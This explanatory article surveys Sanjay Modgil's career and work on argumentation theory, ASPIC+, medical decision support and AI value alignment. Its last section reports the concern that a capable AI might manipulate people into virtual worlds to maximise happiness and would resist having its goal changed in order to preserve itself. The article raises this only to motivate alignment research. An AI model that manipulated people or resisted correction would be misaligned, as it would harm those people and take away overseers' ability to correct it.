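# Sanjay Modgil: career and work in argumentation theory and AI value alignment

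## What has Sanjay Modgil's career been?

Sanjay Modgil is Reader in Artificial Intelligence at King's College London. In British universities, a reader ranks one step below a full professor. His homepage also lists a visiting professorship in the philosophy department of the University of Milan. He works on argumentation theory, the study of how people and machines reach conclusions by weighing arguments against counter-arguments. His best-known work in the field is ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments out of premises and rules, which he developed with the computer scientist Henry Prakken.

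A third title, head of the Reasoning and Planning Group at King's, appears to be out of date. According to King's College London, the group works on symbolic models of reasoning, which are built from explicit statements and rules, and on combining them with machine learning. Underline's *Sanjay Modgil*, a speaker note on a website for recorded conference talks, lists Modgil as the group's head. The note is undated, though one of the two talks listed with it presents a paper from 2024. But King's College London's *Andrew Coles*, the staff profile of a colleague who works on automated planning, names Coles as head, as does Coles's own page, *Dr Andrew Coles*. Modgil may well have led the group before him, but neither man's page gives dates.

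### The ideas the work rests on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines argumentation as the activity of producing and exchanging reasons to support or challenge claims, typically because people are in doubt or disagree. Philosophers, linguists and lawyers study it. Modgil works in its formal and computational branch, which treats arguments as mathematical objects so that a program can work out which ones can still be accepted after objections are considered.

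The logical side of this is non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can force someone to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Everyday reasoning works this way. For example, a doctor knows that a patient has a bacterial infection and that penicillin usually cures such infections, and concludes that the patient should have penicillin. If the doctor then learns that the patient is allergic to it, the doctor has to withdraw that conclusion, although both original premises are still true. This can't happen in classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, where a statement that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

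Argumentation describes this case naturally. The allergy supplied a counter-argument that defeated the argument for penicillin but did not erase it. If a test next week shows that the allergy was a misdiagnosis, that result defeats the counter-argument, and the argument for penicillin holds again.

Arguments often come from argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. A standard example is the appeal to expert opinion: this person is an expert on the subject and asserts the claim, so the claim is presumably true. The conclusion is only presumed because each scheme comes with critical questions, the standard challenges to that type of argument. Here they include whether the person is really an expert on this subject, whether other experts disagree, and whether the expert stands to gain. A question without a good answer weakens the argument, and one that someone answers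 with opposing evidence becomes a counter-argument. This is convenient for a programmer, because the scheme fixes what a participant must supply to make a case and the critical questions fix how another participant can attack it. Both medical systems described below use this approach.

### From databases to the design of clinical trials

Modgil's list of *Recent Publications* goes back to his two student theses. F. Sadri supervised the earlier one, *Transaction Management in a Deductive Database*, which Modgil wrote for a master's degree in computing science. The list doesn't include its date or the university. A deductive database stores rules as well as facts, and uses the rules to derive further facts. For example, it can work out who people's grandparents are from a record of everyone's parents and a rule defining "grandparent". A transaction is a group of changes that must either all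 be made or not be made at all. Rules make transactions harder to manage because changing one stored fact may alter any number of derived ones.

Modgil received a doctorate from the Department of Computing at Imperial College, London, supervised by the logicians Dov Gabbay and Krysia Broda. A library catalogue dates the thesis, *A Labelled System for Practical Reasoning*, to 1999. In a labelled system, an approach that Gabbay developed, every formula has a label that records further information about it, such as its source or how far to trust it. The rules of inference combine the labels as well as the formulas, so the label on a conclusion drawn from a laboratory result and a rumour would reflect both. Modgil has continued to study how to reason when some claims deserve more trust than others, under the name of preferences.

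Nearly all his first publications after the thesis were medical, and Peter Hammond was a recurring co-author. In 2000 he published a paper with Hammond and Jeremy Wyatt on safety in the computer-aided design of chemotherapy plans. A 2002 paper with Hammond and two others combined body measurements with symbolic rules to automate the design of prostheses. He then published two papers on tools for designing clinical trials, one in 2003 and one in 2004 about a program called Design-a-Trial.

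Design-a-Trial is a rule-based decision support system for trial design, which applies expert advice, stored as if-then rules, to the information a user enters. An illustrative rule would be that if the expected difference between two treatments is small, the trial needs more patients. A trial with too few patients can burden all of them without producing a conclusive result. The journal paper has nine authors, including the medical statistician Douglas Altman, and the conference version won a prize for best application paper in 2003.

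Rules like these work well as long as they don't conflict. When one rule recommends a drug and another forbids it, the program needs a way to choose between them, preferably one it can explain to a doctor. Argumentation provides such a way, and in his next job Modgil joined people who were already using it.

### Cancer Research UK and the ASPIC project

By 2004 Modgil was publishing with John Fox, who led the Advanced Computation Laboratory at the charity Cancer Research UK. Their paper of that year proposed a "guardian agent" responsible for safety in medical systems made up of many agents, which are programs that act with some independence on someone's behalf. The best evidence of where Modgil worked at the time is Atkinson's (2005) thesis, *What Should We Do?*, in which she thanks him among her colleagues and gives his affiliation as the Advanced Computation Laboratory. Her doctorate,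 at the University of Liverpool, used an argument scheme and its critical questions to set out how software agents can justify proposals for action and attack each other's. She tried the theory on examples from medicine, law and politics. Atkinson became one of Modgil's co-authors the following year.

In 2006, Modgil and Fox contributed a chapter, *From Arguments to Decisions*, to a volume on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the 1950s, Toulmin had analysed an argument as a claim that rests on data by way of a general warrant and remains open to rebuttal. An argument supports one claim, but a doctor deciding between three treatments needs arguments for and against each of them and a way to compare the results.

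The laboratory also took part in ASPIC (Argumentation Service Platform with Integrated Components), a project with European Union funding. Its aim was to turn scattered theories into software components that other people could build on. ASPIC+ takes its name from this project. Modgil's publications from the project include work with Fox and others on a general model of agents for healthcare organisations. In the same years, he and eight others proposed an Argument Interchange Format, a common notation that would let one argumentation program read another's output.

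### Arguing over a donor organ

The most fully developed application from these years concerned organ transplants. Modgil began publishing on it in 2005 with Ulises Cortés and Pancho Tolchinsky, then a doctoral student, and the work continued until a long journal paper in 2012. It was set in CARREL, a design for a network of software agents that would help select recipients, allocate organs and tissues, and check that each step complied with the law.

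Tolchinsky, Modgil and Cortés took up the problem of usable transplant organs being wasted. Doctors discard some organs because the donor has a feature that generally counts against transplantation, even though a specialist who knew both the donor and the recipient might have good reason to use the organ. If the two sides could argue the point, fewer usable organs would be discarded. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* (Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting model, ProCLAIM. A program called the Mediator Agent shows participants which moves they can make at each point in the dialogue, checks whether their arguments are relevant enough to admit, and evaluates the admitted arguments to assess whether the action should go ahead.

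In a simplified, invented example, a man who smoked heavily for thirty years has died, and one of his lungs could go to a patient on the waiting list. One agent acts for the donor's hospital and another for the patient's transplant team.

The dialogue begins with a proposal, based on a scheme, to transplant a donor's lung because the patient needs one and the donor can supply it. One of the scheme's critical questions is whether the donor has any condition that would make the organ unsafe. The hospital's agent argues that the team should not transplant the lung because the donor smoked heavily, heavy smoking damages lungs, and a damaged lung endangers the recipient. A screening procedure that stopped at this point would discard the lung.

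But the argument from smoking follows a scheme with critical questions too. One is whether smoking has damaged this donor's lungs, and the Mediator offers it to the transplant team's agent. The agent has test results showing clear chest images and normal oxygen uptake, so the smoking is not a reason to reject the organ. The agent is challenging the step from the general rule to the individual case, not the claims that the man smoked or that smoking usually damages lungs. If the agent had replied instead that the donor was generous, the Mediator would have refused the argument as irrelevant.

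The Mediator then evaluates three arguments. The test results defeat the argument from smoking, and nothing defeats the test results, so the proposal to transplant stands. If a surgeon later opens the chest and finds emphysema, that finding defeats the argument from the test results, which reinstates the argument from smoking and reverses the recommendation. This reasoning is non-monotonic, and the reason for each reversal is explicit.

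The difficult cases are those in which both sides have a respectable argument and somebody must judge which is stronger. Logic alone cannot settle, for example, how good the images must be to outweigh thirty years of smoking. One of the team's 2006 papers combined argument schemes with case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up how similar cases turned out. This gives the evaluation some empirical basis, but it does not help much with a combination of donor and recipient that no hospital has seen before. The team did not measure an increase in transplants, and presented a larger supply of organs only as a potential benefit of argumentation.

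### King's College London and the monitoring of contracts

Modgil moved to King's College London between September 2005, when Atkinson wrote that he was at Cancer Research UK, and 2008, when *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues) gave his address as the Department of Computer Science at King's. No official biography gives a more precise date. His King's profile, *Sanjay Modgil*, lists his rank and research interests but no career dates, so the years of his promotions are not public either.

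The 2008 paper came out of the IST-CONTRACT project, and much of Modgil's early work at King's was part of it. His colleagues there included Michael Luck, Nir Oren and Simon Miles. *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, by Miles, Oren and colleagues, describes electronic contracts as machine-readable counterparts of the paper contracts that businesses already exchange. A firm with many contracts may find it hard to tell whether it can honour them all at once, and a program could check this if the contracts were electronic.

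Modgil, Oren and colleagues (2015) also built a system to detect when agents break contracts or norms, described in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*. They note that autonomous agents may act against the good of the system they belong to. One remedy is norms, which specify what an agent must, may and must not do. Norms have force if breaking them leaves an agent worse off than complying, but a breach has to be detected before it can be penalised.

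They tried it on aerospace aftercare, which keeps aircraft running after their sale, with the British company Lost Wax as an industrial partner. A contract might, for example, oblige a repairer to return an engine within ten days. In *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2009) divide the work of checking this between two kinds of agent. Observers report what has happened, such as the engine arriving on the twelfth day, and monitors compare these reports with the norms to decide whether each norm has been kept or broken. The parties to the contract name the observers and agree to trust them, which gives some assurance that the system will report a violation if and only if one has occurred. This assurance depends on the observers being reliable, because if an observer misses a delivery, the monitor will wrongly find the repairer in breach and cannot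 detect the error.

Modgil also worked on argumentation during these years. He and Luck wrote a paper on using it to resolve conflicts between what an agent wants and what norms require of it, and the paper won a prize at a workshop on norms in 2009. His work on reasoning about preferences, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the same year, won a larger prize in 2014.

### CONSULT

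Modgil went back to medicine with CONSULT, a King's College London project that, according to his profile there, used wellness sensors to support patients' decisions about their own healthcare. The first papers appeared in 2018. The project was intended for people with chronic conditions, especially those with several at once, for whom advice that suits one illness can be bad for another. Much of the design work focused on stroke survivors.

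In an invented example of how the argumentation works, a woman who has had a stroke is managing high blood pressure at home, and her back hurts. Ibuprofen relieves back pain, which is an argument for taking it. The critical question is whether anything about this patient makes the drug unsuitable. Her sensor shows that her blood pressure has been high all week, and ibuprofen can raise it further, so there is a counter-argument, and it wins. Paracetamol also relieves pain and, in this example, meets no such objection. A program that reasons this way can show the patient why it recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen, and a 2020 paper by the CONSULT researchers deals with generating such explanations from the arguments. The practical reason for connecting the program to the sensor is that, without the readings, it would have had no objection to the ibuprofen.

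The team also studied the system's users. A 2018 paper reports what patients, clinicians and other stakeholders thought would help or hinder its use, and a 2019 paper describes how stroke survivors took part in the design. In 2018 the system won the prize for best demonstration at an international conference on human-agent interaction. The prize is evidence that the software ran and that other researchers thought well of it, but it doesn't show that patients made better decisions. Neither the King's profile nor Modgil's publication list gives the number of patients who tried the system. A later article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* presents the method for medical decisions more generally.

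### Teaching, Milan and a fellowship in law

According to an older staff page at King's College London, Modgil taught a postgraduate module on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence, as well as courses for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. His research has moved in a similar direction since about 2017, towards how to keep AI systems in line with human values.

From 2016 onwards, Modgil published a series of papers with Marcello D'Agostino, a logician at the University of Milan, on how agents with limited time and computing power can argue rationally. In 2024 they published a book, *Depth-Bounded Reasoning*, with two others, including Dov Gabbay, who had supervised Modgil's doctorate a quarter of a century earlier. That year Modgil also gave two lectures to the Milan philosophers under the title *Truth, Logic and Dialogue*. In the first he developed a pragmatist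 theory of truth, which explains truth through its role in inquiry and practice. In the second he discussed what the theory implies for treating non-monotonic reasoning as a dialogue.

His most recent appointment is in law. King's College London's *Digital Futures Institute announces eleven new Fellows for 2025-26* (2025) names him as co-investigator on *The Praxis-Belief Continuum*, a project led by Niccolò Ridi, a senior lecturer in public international law. Modgil may not formally be a fellow, since the announcement counts eleven fellows for eleven projects, but it says that lead investigators and co-investigators typically both join the institute for six months. The project uses AI to help analyse customary international law, the body of rules that bind states without a treaty. Such a rule exists where states generally follow a practice because they believe that the law requires it. The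 practice is usually easy to observe, but the belief has to be inferred from what governments say when they justify themselves and criticise one another.

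## What did he contribute to argumentation theory?

Modgil's best-known contributions deal with preferences between arguments. He studies how people can argue about which of two conflicting arguments is stronger, and how the outcome should change what they accept. This work builds on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

### Dung's theory

A Dung argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. It leaves out what the arguments are about and how anyone arrived at them. The theory then determines which arguments someone could reasonably accept together.

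Such a set has to be conflict-free, so no member attacks another. It also has to defend its members, so whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A set that meets both conditions is admissible. An admissible set that contains every argument it defends is a complete extension. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains, and a framework can have several preferred extensions.

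The transplant dialogue described earlier has three arguments: the proposal P to transplant the lung, the objection S that the donor smoked, and the test results T. T attacks S, and S attacks P. To find the grounded extension, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Nothing attacks T, and T defends P by attacking S, so the grounded extension is {T, P}. It is also the only preferred extension.

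Suppose now that heavy smoking is also a reason to distrust the tests, so that S and T attack each other. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, {T, P} and {S}. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what every preferred extension contains, accepts nothing. A credulous reasoner may adopt either set but has no basis for choosing between them. To choose, the surgeon needs a reason to trust either S or T more than the other.

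### Arguments about preferences

An obvious remedy is to rank the arguments and count an attack as a defeat only if its target is not stronger than the attacker. Several researchers had done this before Modgil. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, had developed value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a social value and each audience ranks the values in its own way. For an audience that puts life above property, an argument that promotes life withstands an attack from one that promotes property.

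In these systems the ranking comes from outside the argument. But people also argue about rankings, and both sides may have good reasons. Modgil's 2009 paper, *Reasoning About Preferences in Argumentation Frameworks*, made the ranking part of the argument. An argument for preferring A to B attacks B's attack on A, rather than A or B directly. Modgil called a framework with such attacks an extended argumentation framework. The paper won the 2014 Prominent Paper Award of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, according to Modgil's publication list.

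Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* (2008), illustrate the theory with two people who disagree about the day's weather in London. Their conversation contains five arguments:

- A: It will be dry, because the BBC forecast sunshine.
- B: It will be wet, because CNN forecast rain.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- C′: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
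- E: Statistics are a more rigorous basis for the comparison than instinct.

A and B attack each other, so at first either could be accepted. C then attacks B's attack on A. That attack no longer succeeds, A defeats B, and the forecast is dry. C′ supports the opposite preference, so it attacks A's attack on B. Since C and C′ contradict each other, they also attack each other, and the conversation is back at a stalemate one level up. E breaks it by attacking C's attack on C′. Now C′ defeats C, which leaves A's attack on B disabled and B's attack on A in force. The accepted arguments are B, C′ and E, and the forecast is rain. (The paper prints D in place of C′ in this set, evidently a slip, since the example has no argument D.)

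In Dung's theory attacks are fixed, but in Modgil's the success of an attack depends on which preference arguments one has accepted. A newly accepted argument could therefore cancel a defeat that one had used to defend another argument. Dung had proved that in his frameworks an admissible set stays admissible when one adds an argument it defends. To keep this result, Modgil required that every defeat used in a defence itself be defended against any preference argument that would cancel it. With this condition, the main properties of Dung's theory still hold, including the guarantee that at least one preferred extension exists.

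The theory does not determine which preferences are right. E settles the weather dispute only because nobody answers it, and a sixth argument could reopen it. This seems right for a model of debate, but a program that has to act must stop considering arguments at some point, and its decision will then rest on whichever preference happens to be unchallenged.

In a joint paper, Modgil and Bench-Capon connect the theory to value-based argumentation by treating a claim such as "life matters more than property" as an argument, and the choice of audience as an argument one level higher. They also show how to translate this layered framework into an ordinary Dung framework. For each attack, they add an argument meaning "A defeats B", which a preference argument can then attack in the usual way. The same original arguments are still accepted, so programs written for Dung's frameworks can compute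 them. The translation is impractical if it includes every possible audience, because ten values can be ranked in more than three million ways.

One of their examples shows what this adds to a debate about values. Argument L promotes life, while Q and R promote property. Q attacks L, R attacks Q, and L attacks R. If life ranks higher, Q's attack on L fails and the accepted arguments are L and Q. If property ranks higher, L's attack on R fails, R defeats Q, and the accepted arguments are L and R. L is acceptable either way, yet earlier dialogue games forced a speaker defending L to commit to a ranking. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's version, the speaker can win without committing to one. They follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that people more often arrive at a ranking of values through practical reasoning than start with one. The two continued to work together, applying extended frameworks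 to case law in 2009 and to norms in 2019.

### Building arguments with ASPIC+

Modgil and Prakken point out in a 2018 handbook chapter that Dung's theory gives no guidance on how to construct arguments or identify attacks. A careless construction can lead a program to accept statements that contradict each other. The ASPIC project had begun to supply general definitions of rules, arguments and attacks. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud formulated rationality postulates, which are conditions that the results should meet, and proved that a version of ASPIC without preferences satisfies them.

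Prakken introduced ASPIC+ in a 2010 paper he wrote alone. It covered a wider range of systems, and he proved that, under certain assumptions, the postulates still held once preferences were added. The basic design is therefore his, and his joint papers with Modgil revised and generalised it. The fullest account is *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018), a corrected version of a 2013 paper.

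ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying argumentation systems. What the user supplies includes a logical language, a definition of which statements conflict, premises, and rules. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may attack, or ordinary premises, which people may challenge. Rules are either strict or defeasible. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule, such as "penguins are birds", must always accept its conclusion. A defeasible rule, such as "birds fly", requires this only if there is no good reason to do otherwise. Defeasible rules can also encode argument schemes such as the appeal to expert opinion. An argument is a tree that leads from premises through rules to a conclusion.

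An opponent can attack an argument only at its uncertain points. For example, someone might argue that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds fly. An undermining attack denies an ordinary premise, for instance by showing that Tweety is a toy. A rebutting attack gives a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as that Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't fly. An undercutting attack targets the inference itself. In the standard example, from the philosopher John Pollock, someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The light removes the reason for thinking the object is red, without being evidence that it is some other color.

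Preferences then determine which attacks become defeats. A rebutting or undermining attack normally succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than the part of the argument it attacks. For example, the penguin argument defeats the argument that Tweety flies if one prefers rules about a narrower class to rules about a wider one. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences because, Modgil and Prakken reason, it already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference.

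Whole arguments can be ranked using a ranking of their parts. The weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain premises and defeasible rules that the arguments use. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules applied, or an argument's premises if it has no defeasible rules. Neither comparison is possible in Dung's original theory, where arguments have no parts.

### The rationality postulates

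Caminada and Amgoud's postulates apply to the complete extensions, and therefore to the grounded and preferred ones too. Modgil states them plainly in the tutorial slides *The ASPIC+ Framework for Structured Argumentation*. The premises and conclusions of the accepted arguments must be consistent. Whoever accepts an argument must accept all the smaller arguments inside it. Any conclusion that follows strictly from accepted conclusions must also have an accepted argument for it.

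An invented example shows why these are easy to violate. A hospital manager has three pieces of uncertain information: Anna is on duty tonight, Ben is on duty tonight, and if Anna is on duty then Ben is not. Any two of them imply that the third is false. If a premise could rebut a deduction against it, "Ben is on duty" could rebut the deduction that he is not. The other two premises could be defended in the same way, and the manager could accept all three.

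ASPIC+ prevents this by ruling out rebuttals of conclusions that follow by a strict rule. Anyone who wants to keep Ben on the rota has to attack one of the premises from which his absence follows. This is possible only if the strict rules work in every direction, so that Ben's presence and the rule about the two of them imply Anna's absence. If the three pieces of information are equally reliable, there are three preferred extensions, each keeping two of them and rejecting the third.

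The problem could return if the preferences ranked each deduction below the premise it attacked, because all the attacks would then fail. Modgil and Prakken therefore require the ranking to be "reasonable". The main condition is that, in a group of arguments, the ranking must not place every member above the argument that combines all the others. They prove that the postulates hold for every ranking that meets their definition.

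### What the joint papers changed

In Prakken's 2010 version, as in earlier work on preferences, a set of arguments was conflict-free if no member defeated another. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions could in principle belong to the same conflict-free set if a preference stopped the attack between them from succeeding. In *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2011) proposed counting a set as conflict-free only if no member attacks another. They argued that two statements are incompatible whichever of them one prefers, and that preferences should only determine which attacks a debater can use effectively.

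Under the older definition, Dung's results hold automatically, but proving that accepted conclusions are consistent depends on the preferences, whereas under the newer one consistency is automatic and the proof of Dung's results depends on the preferences. Modgil and Prakken also prove that both definitions give the same admissible and complete extensions when the rules are well-behaved and the preferences reasonable. The newer definition is therefore mainly a better account of what a conflict is, and seldom changes what a program will accept.

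Modgil and Prakken made a more practical addition by covering systems in which all reasoning is deductive and only the premises are uncertain. They believed they were the first to prove the postulates for classical-logic argumentation with preferences. They also corrected a condition in Prakken's 2010 paper that had allowed counter-examples to some of its results.

Modgil and Prakken argued that defeasible reasons are an essential part of how people reason, so a theory meant to connect logic with human debate has to represent them. They were replying to some researchers on deductive systems who saw no need for defeasible rules, since one can treat "birds fly" as an uncertain premise. Prakken and Modgil's *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework* (2012) answered other critics and described the aim as uniting two lines of research, one that allowed attacks only on defeasible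 inferences and one that allowed them only on premises.

ASPIC+ takes preferences as given, a limitation that extended frameworks were designed to remove. Modgil and Prakken's *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2010) combined the two theories, so that arguments about preferences have premises and rules like any others. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* (2017) extended the combination to persuasion dialogues, in which the participants build up the premises and rules as they speak.

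### The error in the 2013 paper

The 2013 paper contained a mistake about preferences. Sjur Dyrkolbotn found it and wrote to Modgil and Prakken. Dung published a counter-example at a conference in 2014 and a variation on Dyrkolbotn's counter-example in a 2016 article. Modgil and Prakken explain the mistake in *Corrigendum for A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018).

Their example has four uncertain premises, any three of which imply that the fourth is false. For instance, these could be reports that Petra, Quentin, Rosa and Sam are each in a car that holds three people. One witness reports on Petra and Quentin, and another on Rosa and Sam. Each witness's two reports are equally reliable, but nobody can compare the two witnesses.

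The 2013 paper used an "elitist" comparison, in which one group of premises is no stronger than another if at least one of its members is no stronger than every member of the other. A group was strictly weaker if this held in only one direction. The reports about Petra, Quentin and Rosa are no stronger than the report about Sam, because Rosa's is no stronger than his. The reverse fails, because Sam's report can't be compared with Petra's. The three reports therefore counted as strictly weaker than Sam's, although none of them individually is weaker than his. The same happens with the other three combinations, so all four deductions fail to defeat their targets, and a program could accept that all four people are in the car, along with four proofs that they are not.

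The correction defines one group as strictly weaker than another if some member of it is strictly weaker than every member of the other. Rosa's report is only equal to Sam's, so the attacks now succeed and the contradiction disappears. Prakken's 2010 paper had already used this definition, so the joint 2013 paper had introduced the fault. Restoring his definition was not enough, because the 2013 paper also gave a general test meant to identify comparisons that produce reasonable rankings, and this example passed it. Modgil and Prakken also corrected the test and reported that the paper's other results were unaffected.

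The elitist definition goes wrong only when some premises cannot be compared. When all premises are ranked on a single scale of reliability, the old and new versions agree. But the flaw still matters, because incomparable sources are common in practice and ASPIC+ was supposed to guarantee consistency.

### Reasoners with limited time

The guarantees of ASPIC+ also assume that the reasoner has constructed every argument its premises and rules allow, but with classical logic there are infinitely many. Standard versions of classical-logic argumentation also require checking that each argument's premises are consistent and that none of them is superfluous. No algorithm can do these checks for all of first-order logic, and even in simpler logics they can take far too long.

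Modgil's papers with Marcello D'Agostino address this problem. In the hospital rota example, suppose the manager has made only one deduction, that Ben is not on duty because Anna is, and considers it weaker than the direct report that Ben is on duty, so its attack on the report fails. The other two deductions would have exposed the contradiction, but the manager has not made them and so accepts all three statements.

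D'Agostino and Modgil solve this by dividing an argument's premises into those the speaker is committed to and those the speaker supposes for the sake of argument, because the other side is committed to them. Socrates argued this way, and could show that someone's views were inconsistent without holding any of them himself. In the example, a critic supposes the manager's three statements and derives a contradiction. The critic isn't committed to any of the premises, which leaves nothing to attack. The objection succeeds whatever the preferences are, since nobody can sensibly prefer an inconsistent set of commitments. The manager only has to notice that two arguments have opposite conclusions and put their premises together.

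The same device protects against contamination, in which irrelevant information upsets a sound conclusion. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if a database contains both "the invoice is paid" and "the invoice is not paid", a program could derive that Ben is not on duty and use this to attack a good report that he is. Standard systems avoid this by checking every argument for consistency beforehand. In D'Agostino and Modgil's approach, the program can build the bad argument, and an objector then defeats it by pointing out that its premises contradict each other. They developed the approach for classical logic in a 2018 journal article and extended it to ASPIC+ in 2020.

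Supposition also lets a reasoner reach conclusions that the standard theory misses. *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (2025), by Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, gives the example of a university department with £2,000 for conferences. The department would rather attend A and B than C, but it can't afford both A and B, and attending both would leave no time for C. It seems obvious that the department can go to C, because the only obstacle is a plan it can't pay for. The objection to C is that the department will attend A and B. The reply is that, given the budget, anyone who supposes attendance at A has to give up B. In a standard system, the person replying would have to be committed to A. The grounded extension leaves A undecided, so the reply is unavailable and C remains in doubt. In the paper's system, the person replying only has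 to suppose A, so C is accepted.

The 2025 paper compares this approach with preferred subtheories, Gerhard Brewka's method for reasoning with inconsistent beliefs. The method sorts beliefs into layers by priority, keeps as many from the top layer as are consistent, then adds as many as possible from each lower layer in turn. This can produce more than one set of beliefs. The conference example produces two, one with A and C and one with B and C. Van Berkel and colleagues prove that a conclusion follows from at least one of these sets exactly when an argument for it belongs to at least one preferred extension. Earlier work had shown this only for stable extensions. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it, so checking one means examining the entire framework. A game between a proponent and an opponent, of the kind Modgil and Caminada described in 2009, can establish that an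 argument belongs to a preferred extension, and such games are easier to turn into dialogues between people and AI systems.

A 2024 paper by D'Agostino and Modgil relaxes another restriction of ASPIC+ by allowing people to rebut a deduced conclusion directly, as they do in ordinary debate, without losing consistency. The match with Brewka's method is still incomplete for cautious reasoners. Every conclusion in the grounded extension follows from each preferred subtheory, but van Berkel and colleagues give a counter-example to the converse and only conjecture how to complete the match.

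## Why did he turn to value alignment, and what does he propose?

Modgil's work on norms led him to value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their goals in ways that accord with human values. The contract-monitoring project treated a broken norm as a violation for a program to detect so that someone could penalise it. In 2016 he and Trevor Bench-Capon asked when an agent should break a norm. Their answer required agents that could reason about values, and in 2017 Modgil proposed that people and AI systems should do this reasoning together.

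### Rules that a machine should break

Designers usually make software agents obey norms by removing the forbidden actions, or by leaving them available and giving the agents rules, often with penalties. In *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016), Bench-Capon and Modgil find both methods inadequate. Removing actions is like putting up bollards to keep cars out of a park. The bollards protect visitors, but they also block the ambulance if someone has a heart attack. A rule backed by a fine would let the ambulance in, but it gives the driver a reason to stay out. Either method can work if the designer has foreseen every situation, but nobody can do that for a machine on public roads.

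Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that an agent should reason about the values a norm serves. In Britain, driving on the left serves safety and progress. Suppose something is blocking the left lane and a car is coming the other way. Each driver can carry on, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. A driver who stops behind the obstacle is safe but makes no progress. Changing lane works if the oncoming driver stops but causes a head-on collision if that driver carries on, so most people would wait. If no car is coming, changing lane serves both values. The agent should then break the norm by changing lane rather than mounting the pavement, where there might be people.

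The outcome depends on how the agent ranks the values and on which values someone has attached to each action. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings and then begs for food. They consider three versions in which the events are nearly the same but the values differ. If refusing serves the ant's pleasure and giving saves the grasshopper's life, the ant should give. If refusing serves justice and giving serves compassion, refusal is easier to defend. If the ant enjoyed the singing, the food is payment for a service, and justice requires the ant to hand it over.

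An agent therefore needs an acceptable set of values and an acceptable ranking of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest taking these from court decisions, which often depend on a ranking, and from stories with a moral. They reject data mining because it finds common patterns, whereas the decision to break a norm concerns exceptions. They accept that cases and stories may support several rankings. These sources also can't supply a ranking for a question that no court or storyteller has considered. Modgil lists a longer journal version from 2017. Two years later, Bench-Capon and Modgil's follow-up, *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, represented exceptions as arguments that attack attacks.

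### The argument of 2017

In 2017 Modgil gave a talk in Lisbon on what logic-based argument and dialogue could contribute to the "value loading problem", the problem of getting human values into a machine. He gave the full argument that year in a workshop paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, which he calls a position paper and a personal vision. In teaching, "scaffolding" means support that helps a learner to reason.

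Modgil starts from a concern he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable system may achieve the goal its operator set in a way that harms the operator. His own example is an AI told to maximise human happiness. If happiness depends mainly on brain chemistry and only slightly on outward circumstances, the AI might manipulate people into living more and more of their lives in virtual worlds, for their own benefit. Correcting the mistake could be difficult, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and stop anyone from changing the goal.

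One response is to have the machine learn human values as it goes along. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Modgil objects that this treats actions as a guide to values and people as competent judges of ethical questions. But people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right, especially about new technology. He mentions the British government's committee on human fertilisation and embryology, which the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired and whose work led to a law in 1990. The committee could not have worked out what to allow by observing past behaviour, because the techniques were new.

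The objection about bad behaviour is the weaker of these, because a program can treat conduct as evidence without copying it. It could infer from someone's repeated attempts to give up smoking that this person would rather not smoke. Researchers who favour learning also don't necessarily want to fix one list of values in advance. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. If people have not yet worked out what they think about editing embryos, a program has no settled preference to infer, however well it observes them.

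Modgil then turns to psychology for evidence that people work such things out better together. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved for communication. A listener who believes everything is easy to exploit, so listeners learned to demand reasons and look for flaws in them, and speakers learned to supply reasons. This explains why people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already believe. In a group, other people look for counter-arguments, and the result is usually better. Modgil states that the theory applies only if the participants share an interest in finding the truth or making the right decision.

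Modgil concludes that humans and AI systems should exchange arguments about ethical questions, as people do when they face a difficult choice. He calls this "value deliberation", in contrast to value learning. The AI would contribute information and a longer view of the consequences, and the people would contribute their values. According to his page at King's College London, the long-term aim is AI that makes decisions in line with human values and may also improve human moral understanding.

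The argument is weakest where it moves from human groups to groups that include AI. Mercier and Sperber's evidence concerns people, who can usually follow each other's arguments well enough to find the flaws. Modgil wants AI in the discussion because it has far better access to information, but that also makes its mistakes harder for a person to catch.

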